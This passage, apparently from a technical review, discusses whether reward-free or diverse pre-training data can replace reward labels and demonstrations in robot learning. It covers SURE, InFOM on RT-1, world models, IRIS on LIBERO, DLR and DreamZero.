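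$$\Gamma_{\text{off}}(\mathcal{D}) + \frac{2\alpha_b}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi^*}}\big[\sigma_b(s,a)^2\big]}.$$

Here $\Gamma_{\text{off}}(\mathcal{D})$ depends on the recorded transitions, not their labels. The rest depends on how uncertain the rewards are in the states that the optimal policy $\pi^*$ visits, so labels in other states do little to reduce it.

Suppose the concentrability example has 12 labels for the cube in the drawer, 12 for the gripper, 16 for the table and none for the blue cube, and the stacking policy divides its time between these locations as before. With $\sigma^2 = 1/(1+n)$, the square root is about 0.67. One label for a finished stack would reduce it to 0.49, whereas one more for a cube on the table would reduce it by only about 0.04 per cent.

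Nobody knows the optimal policy while choosing labels, so Zhang and colleagues introduce an approximation called SURE. After each new label, the agent updates its reward predictor and policy. SURE then selects states with uncertain rewards from which the agent could reach the states it currently values most. It uses both criteria because uncertainty alone might waste labels on states far from any useful route, and closeness to valued states alone would rely too heavily on a predictor that may be wrong. Across several environments and offline RL algorithms, SURE performed almost as well as agents given every reward, using only a small share of the labels.

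### Can more reward-free data replace labels?

The error bound of Hu and colleagues implies that unlabelled data cannot remove the error in the rewards. Even with unlimited unlabelled data, the agent would still have to solve a *linear bandit*, a simpler problem in which it only has to learn the rewards. The bound of Zhang and colleagues implies the same, because more transitions can reduce $\Gamma_{\text{off}}(\mathcal{D})$ but provide no rewards.

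Reward-free data may still reduce the number of labels an agent needs. If pre-training produces features that distinguish stacked cubes from hovering ones, a few labels could be enough to learn the difference. FB can benefit this way because it infers tasks from pre-trained features. InFOM's reward predictor is a separate network that takes the state directly and trains only on labels, so a larger pre-training set does not improve its predictions for a given state. More varied recordings also give people more to label, which matters if the original recordings contain no successes.

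The AntMaze results show how much unlabelled data can add when the labelled examples already include some successes. The unlabelled recordings could teach the robot how to move through the maze, while the expert data showed which destination earned a reward.

None of the studies cited here appears to vary the number of labels and the amount of reward-free data together over a wide range. Zheng and colleagues varied the amount of pre-training data on Cheetah and Quadruped, and the number of labels on the cube and puzzle tasks. In the Hopper experiment, Yu and colleagues varied the quality of both the labeled and the reward-free data but kept the number of labels at 10,000.

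Researchers could directly test whether reward-free data can replace reward labels by pre-training agents on 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million transitions, then giving each agent 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 labels for the same task. Every agent would fine-tune on the same states and actions, with some of the rewards hidden, so that extra labels wouldn't also provide extra experience. If an agent with more pre-training data and 5,000 labels matched one with less pre-training data and 50,000 labels, the reward-free data would have replaced some of the labels. If success with 5,000 labels stayed the same at every pre-training size, the labels would be limiting success.

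## Evidence from robot data

A simulated robot can collect data unattended, but a physical robot needs someone to supervise it, reset its surroundings and usually control it. Most robot datasets therefore consist of human demonstrations of tasks, and most methods that learn from them imitate the recorded actions or predict what comes next. These methods need no reward labels, but there are often too few demonstrations.

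### InFOM's test on RT-1

Zheng and colleagues tested InFOM, an offline RL method, on RT-1, a set of 73,499 recorded episodes in which a real Google robot picks up, places and moves 17 objects in office kitchens. A frozen encoder compressed the camera images, and the trained policy then had to pick up a Coke can in simulation. Across four seeds, InFOM did 34 per cent better than the best of three baselines: behavioural cloning, ReBRAC, and ReBRAC with pre-trained image features.

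This result is weak evidence about unseen goals, because Zheng and colleagues pre-trained on all 73,499 episodes without rewards and then fine-tuned on the same episodes with rewards. They reused the data because separate robot datasets for the two stages are hard to collect. If the robot grasps a can anywhere in the recordings, the agent trains on that grasp and its reward before the evaluation. The pre-training data also contain no states or actions that are missing from the labelled data. The 34 per cent figure measures how well different methods use one dataset of fixed size and variety.

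To test an unseen goal, a researcher could remove every episode with a can from the pre-training set, pre-train an agent on the rest, and fine-tune it on a small labelled sample of the removed episodes. Comparing this agent with one trained only on that sample would show how much the pre-training had helped.

### World models and narrow recordings

Zhao, Scannell and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Guiding World Models with Non-Curated Data*, used recordings without rewards to pre-train a *world model*, which predicts future camera images from past images and actions. The agent then practised each task online, fitted a reward predictor, and improved its policy on trajectories generated by the world model.

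The data are 60,000 trajectories from simulated robots. In 10,000 of them, curiosity-driven agents control five different bodies. In the other 50,000, a robot arm attempts the 50 tasks of the Meta-World benchmark, with enough noise in its actions to make many attempts fail. Each of these two sets had its own world model, so only the model for the first set learned from several robots.

Across 72 tasks, with 150,000 online samples per task, the full method scored nearly twice as high as two methods that learned from scratch, which needed 3.3 to 6.7 times as many samples to match it. An earlier workshop version, *Generalist World Model Pre-Training for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025), reported an advantage of about 35 per cent.

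Pre-training alone was much less reliable. It helped on Walker run, where the recordings were exploratory, but did not work well on the Meta-World tasks, where the recordings were narrower. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the recordings and the agent's early practice. The model predicts badly in states it has not seen, and if the agent never finds a reward, further training on its narrow experience makes the model forget what it learned earlier. The imagined trajectories also start only from states the agent has reached.

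They added two techniques to fix this. *Experience rehearsal* finds old recordings that begin with a similar image and keeps training the model on them. *Execution guidance* trains an imitation policy on those recordings and lets it take control for part of some episodes. Both helped on the arm tasks and on a difficult Cheetah task. However, when Zhao and colleagues replaced some or all of the retrieved recordings with ones far from the task, performance on three arm tasks held up. Relevance may therefore matter less than their explanation suggests.

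The contrast between Walker and Meta-World agrees with the ExORL finding that exploratory data transfer better, but the robots and tasks differ as well as the data. The Meta-World recordings also include attempts at every test task, so those goals were not unseen. Pre-training the world model iVideoGPT on real recordings from many robots also gave only slightly better results on Meta-World than learning from scratch.

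### Random movement as pre-training data

*IRIS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind SURE) used random movement to prepare a robot arm for imitation. Its video planner first generates a picture of how the scene should look five steps later. An *inverse dynamics model* then infers the actions that would turn the current scene into that picture. This model is trained to predict recorded actions, and neither stage uses RL.

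Random movement suits this model because any two moments in a recording, together with the actions between them, make a training example. Zhang and colleagues recorded 1.92 million random transitions in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each. The demonstrations, 50 per task, contain only 339,000 transitions in total.

A pilot study used frames from successful demonstrations in place of the planner's pictures, so that bad pictures could not cause a failure. The inverse dynamics model was trained on 30 of the 50 demonstrations for each task and tested from the starting arrangements of all 50. It succeeded 76.7 per cent of the time from the 30 arrangements seen in training but only 19.5 per cent from the 20 held-out ones. Pre-training on random movement raised these rates to 87.7 and 56.5 per cent.

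When the planner supplied the pictures, pre-training raised success on the held-out arrangements from 38.0 to 73.0 per cent. The planner had trained on videos of all 50 demonstrations, including the held-out ones, so only the inverse dynamics model faced new arrangements. The tasks were also familiar, so this tests unseen starting arrangements more than unseen goals.

Zhang and colleagues then varied the number of demonstrations used for fine-tuning. They state the average success rates for only two of the demonstration counts below, and plot the rest.

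| Demonstrations per task | Share of full set | Success with pre-training | Gain from pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | plotted only | 64.7 points |
| 5 | 10% | plotted only | 38.0 points |
| 10 | 20% | 89.3% | plotted only |
| 50 | 100% | 95.4% | 2.7 points |

A gain of 64.7 points means that the model without pre-training succeeded at most 35.3 per cent of the time with one demonstration per task. With all 50 demonstrations, it succeeded about 92.7 per cent of the time, so pre-training could add at most about 7.3 points.

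The effect of adding demonstrations differed between the suites. Going from 10 to 50 per task raised success from 76.7 to 96.3 per cent on LIBERO-Long, which has the longest tasks, but lowered it slightly on LIBERO-Spatial, from 92.9 to 90.8 per cent. Most of the remaining failures on LIBERO-Spatial came from one task in which the planner generated images of the bowl rising before the gripper had closed on it, an error that more demonstrations for the inverse dynamics model can't correct.

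These budgets count only demonstrations with recorded actions. The planner always trained on the full set of videos, so a budget of one demonstration means one set of action labels and 50 videos per task.

### Co-training and transfer

Zhang and colleagues also tried *co-training*, in which the model learns from random movement and demonstrations together, in equal proportions. On LIBERO-Goal, with the same total number of training samples, co-training matched the two-stage method at 10 and 50 demonstrations per task, but fell 23.3 points behind at five and 50.1 points behind at one. The random data were therefore enough to explain the gain with 10 or 50 demonstrations, but the order of training mattered a great deal with five or one.

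Co-training probably did worse because it overfit the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues report 200 passes through the data in each stage. If they kept that number at every budget, two-stage training used each demonstrated transition 200 times. Co-training, which draws half of its samples from demonstrations, would have used each one about 14,000 times when there were ten demonstrations in total, one for each task. This assumes about 170 transitions per demonstration, the average across LIBERO. A smaller share of demonstrations in the mixture might have closed much of the gap. The co-training results also come from a single seed.

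Pre-training on random movement also helped in scenes where none had been recorded. Zhang and colleagues pre-trained a model only on random movement from LIBERO-Long and fine-tuned it on each of the other suites. With five demonstrations per task, average success was 31.0 points higher than without pre-training, and with ten it was 11.7 points higher.

Zhang and colleagues compared versions with and without pre-training on a real arm, using five tasks with 50 demonstrations and 30 trials each. The overall success rate was 75.3 per cent with pre-training on random movement and 62.0 per cent without it. The gain was 17 to 23 percentage points for putting a lemon on a plate, putting one in a drawer and closing a microwave door. For inserting a block and hanging a mug, the two versions differed by one or two successes. Random movement may seldom produce the exact contacts that those two tasks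 require, and they suggest that guided exploration could cover more of them.

None of these experiments separates the effect of variety from the effect of quantity, because the models without pre-training were trained without the 1.92 million extra transitions. Pre-training on the same number of transitions from a few repeated movements would show whether the variety was necessary.

### Several ways to do the same task

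In *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind GOAT, held the amount of data roughly fixed. They used RL to produce recordings of 90 LIBERO tasks, then trained large *vision-language-action models* to imitate the recordings. These models choose actions based on camera images and a written instruction, and were never trained by RL themselves.

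An ordinary RL agent tends to settle on one way of doing a task, whereas Yang and colleagues' method, DLR, preserves several. It sorts the states in human demonstrations into three patterns, trains a small policy to imitate each pattern, and then improves the policy with a reward for success. In one task, a robot arm has to turn a book upright to fit it into a holder, and DLR learned to turn it both clockwise and anticlockwise. The average distance between DLR's trajectories was 26.4, compared with 10.5 for ordinary RL, although the overall direction of movement varied almost equally with both methods.

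After pre-training, the models trained briefly on human demonstrations of tasks from four other LIBERO suites. The table shows their average success on those tasks.

| Model | No pre-training on the 90 tasks | Ordinary RL data | DLR data |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.2% | 13.5% | 16.5% |
| OpenVLA | 5.9% | 9.4% | 16.7% |

The two kinds of RL data had about the same number of trajectories, so the difference in results must come mainly from their content. That difference is only 3 points for π0, and Yang and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between pre-training runs. The tasks were new to pre-training, but not to fine-tuning. Adding DLR trajectories for each of the 90 tasks also raised later success, and Yang and colleagues report that data from ordinary RL did not scale this way. More data may therefore help mainly when the new recordings are not near-copies of the old ones.

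### Diverse trajectories that fail the task

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding diversity directly. The policy receives a pattern number $z$, and a second network tries to guess that number from the state $s$. The bonus is

$$r_{\text{div}}(s,z) = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z),$$

where $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct pattern and $p(z)$ is the probability of picking it at random. With three equally likely patterns, a familiar state that gives the pattern away earns $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. In a state that the policy has never visited, the network can only guess, so the bonus is about 0.

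The bonus discourages exploration. Suppose the arm has to close a drawer and gets a task reward only when it shuts. The arm can earn the bonus at every step by moving its hand to three different places, none of them near the drawer. If it tries something new, it loses the bonus immediately, while the reward for closing the drawer may be many steps away.

Policies trained with this bonus produced trajectories that looked varied from above but did not reliably close the drawer. DLR avoids this problem by searching for variety only among successful demonstrations. Its recordings were also better pre-training data. Models that imitated them did better on all four suites than models that imitated the bonus-trained trajectories, after one, two and three rounds of fine-tuning.

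The comparison varies data quality as well as diversity, so it does not show that diversity itself was harmful. Failed attempts also do more harm in imitation learning, because the model learns to repeat them. An offline RL agent or an inverse dynamics model could learn what the arm's movements do from a failed attempt, as IRIS did from random movements.

### DreamZero

DreamZero, the 14-billion-parameter model in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, predicts future video and the robot's actions together. It starts from a video generator trained on web video, then trains on demonstrations in which people control robots remotely. Its training combines prediction with imitation and uses no rewards.

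The researchers collected about 500 hours of demonstrations with a two-armed robot in 22 environments, including homes, shops and offices. They favoured a wide range of useful tasks over repetition. The 7,200 episodes last about 4.4 minutes on average, and each contains about 42 smaller tasks.

One version of the model trained on 500 hours of diverse data and the other on 500 hours of repetitive data, so the number of hours does not explain the diverse version's 17-point lead in progress. The repetitive set covered 70 tasks, with many demonstrations of each and similar object positions. The lead is about 2.2 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the test used only easy tasks, such as moving fruit and wiping up a mess, in new places with new objects. The diverse data included tasks of these kinds, so the result supports variety for unseen environments but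 does not show whether variety helps with unseen tasks.

Model size made a larger difference. Trained on the same diverse data, a 5-billion-parameter version made 21 per cent progress, compared with 50 per cent for the full model. Vision-language-action models of similar sizes that had no earlier training on robot data made no progress. As with the offline RL algorithms on ExORL, varied data helped only some methods.

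### Tasks absent from the robot data

The researchers also tested DreamZero, trained on the diverse data alone, on ten tasks absent from its demonstrations, including ironing, untying shoelaces and stacking cubes. They define a task by its movement and type of object, so folding socks counts as unseen if the data include only shirts, but folding a shirt of a new colour does not. DreamZero made 39.5 per cent progress on average on the unseen tasks, compared with 16.3 per cent for the best vision-language-action model, which had trained on thousands of hours of other robot data before learning from the same 500 hours. On ten seen tasks, DreamZero made 62.2 per cent progress.

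Progress gives credit for partly finishing a task, so it can be much higher than the success rate. The researchers trained another version on DROID, a varied public dataset from a single-armed robot, and tested it on 20 tasks whose verbs never occur in that dataset. This version made 49 per cent progress but completed 9 of 40 trials (22.5 per cent). One of the vision-language-action models made 33 per cent progress and completed 3 trials. Such models often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction, which could earn partial credit.

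A task that is missing from the robot data may still appear in the video generator's training data. Web videos probably show people ironing and untying shoelaces, so DreamZero may need the robot data mainly to learn which actions produce the movements it predicts. The researchers report that most failures came from bad video predictions, not from the actions. The result therefore doesn't show that 500 varied hours of robot data would be enough for a model that wasn't trained on web video.

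A small amount of relevant video may have helped further. When the researchers added 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the unseen tasks, with no recorded robot actions, progress on those tasks rose from 38.3 to 54.3 per cent. Twenty minutes of video from a different robot raised it to 55.4 per cent. With only a few trials per task, both gains are less than 1.5 times their standard errors, if the errors are independent. The tasks were no longer entirely unseen, because the training data now included video of them. The researchers did not vary the number of hours of robot data and leave the effect of dataset size to future work.
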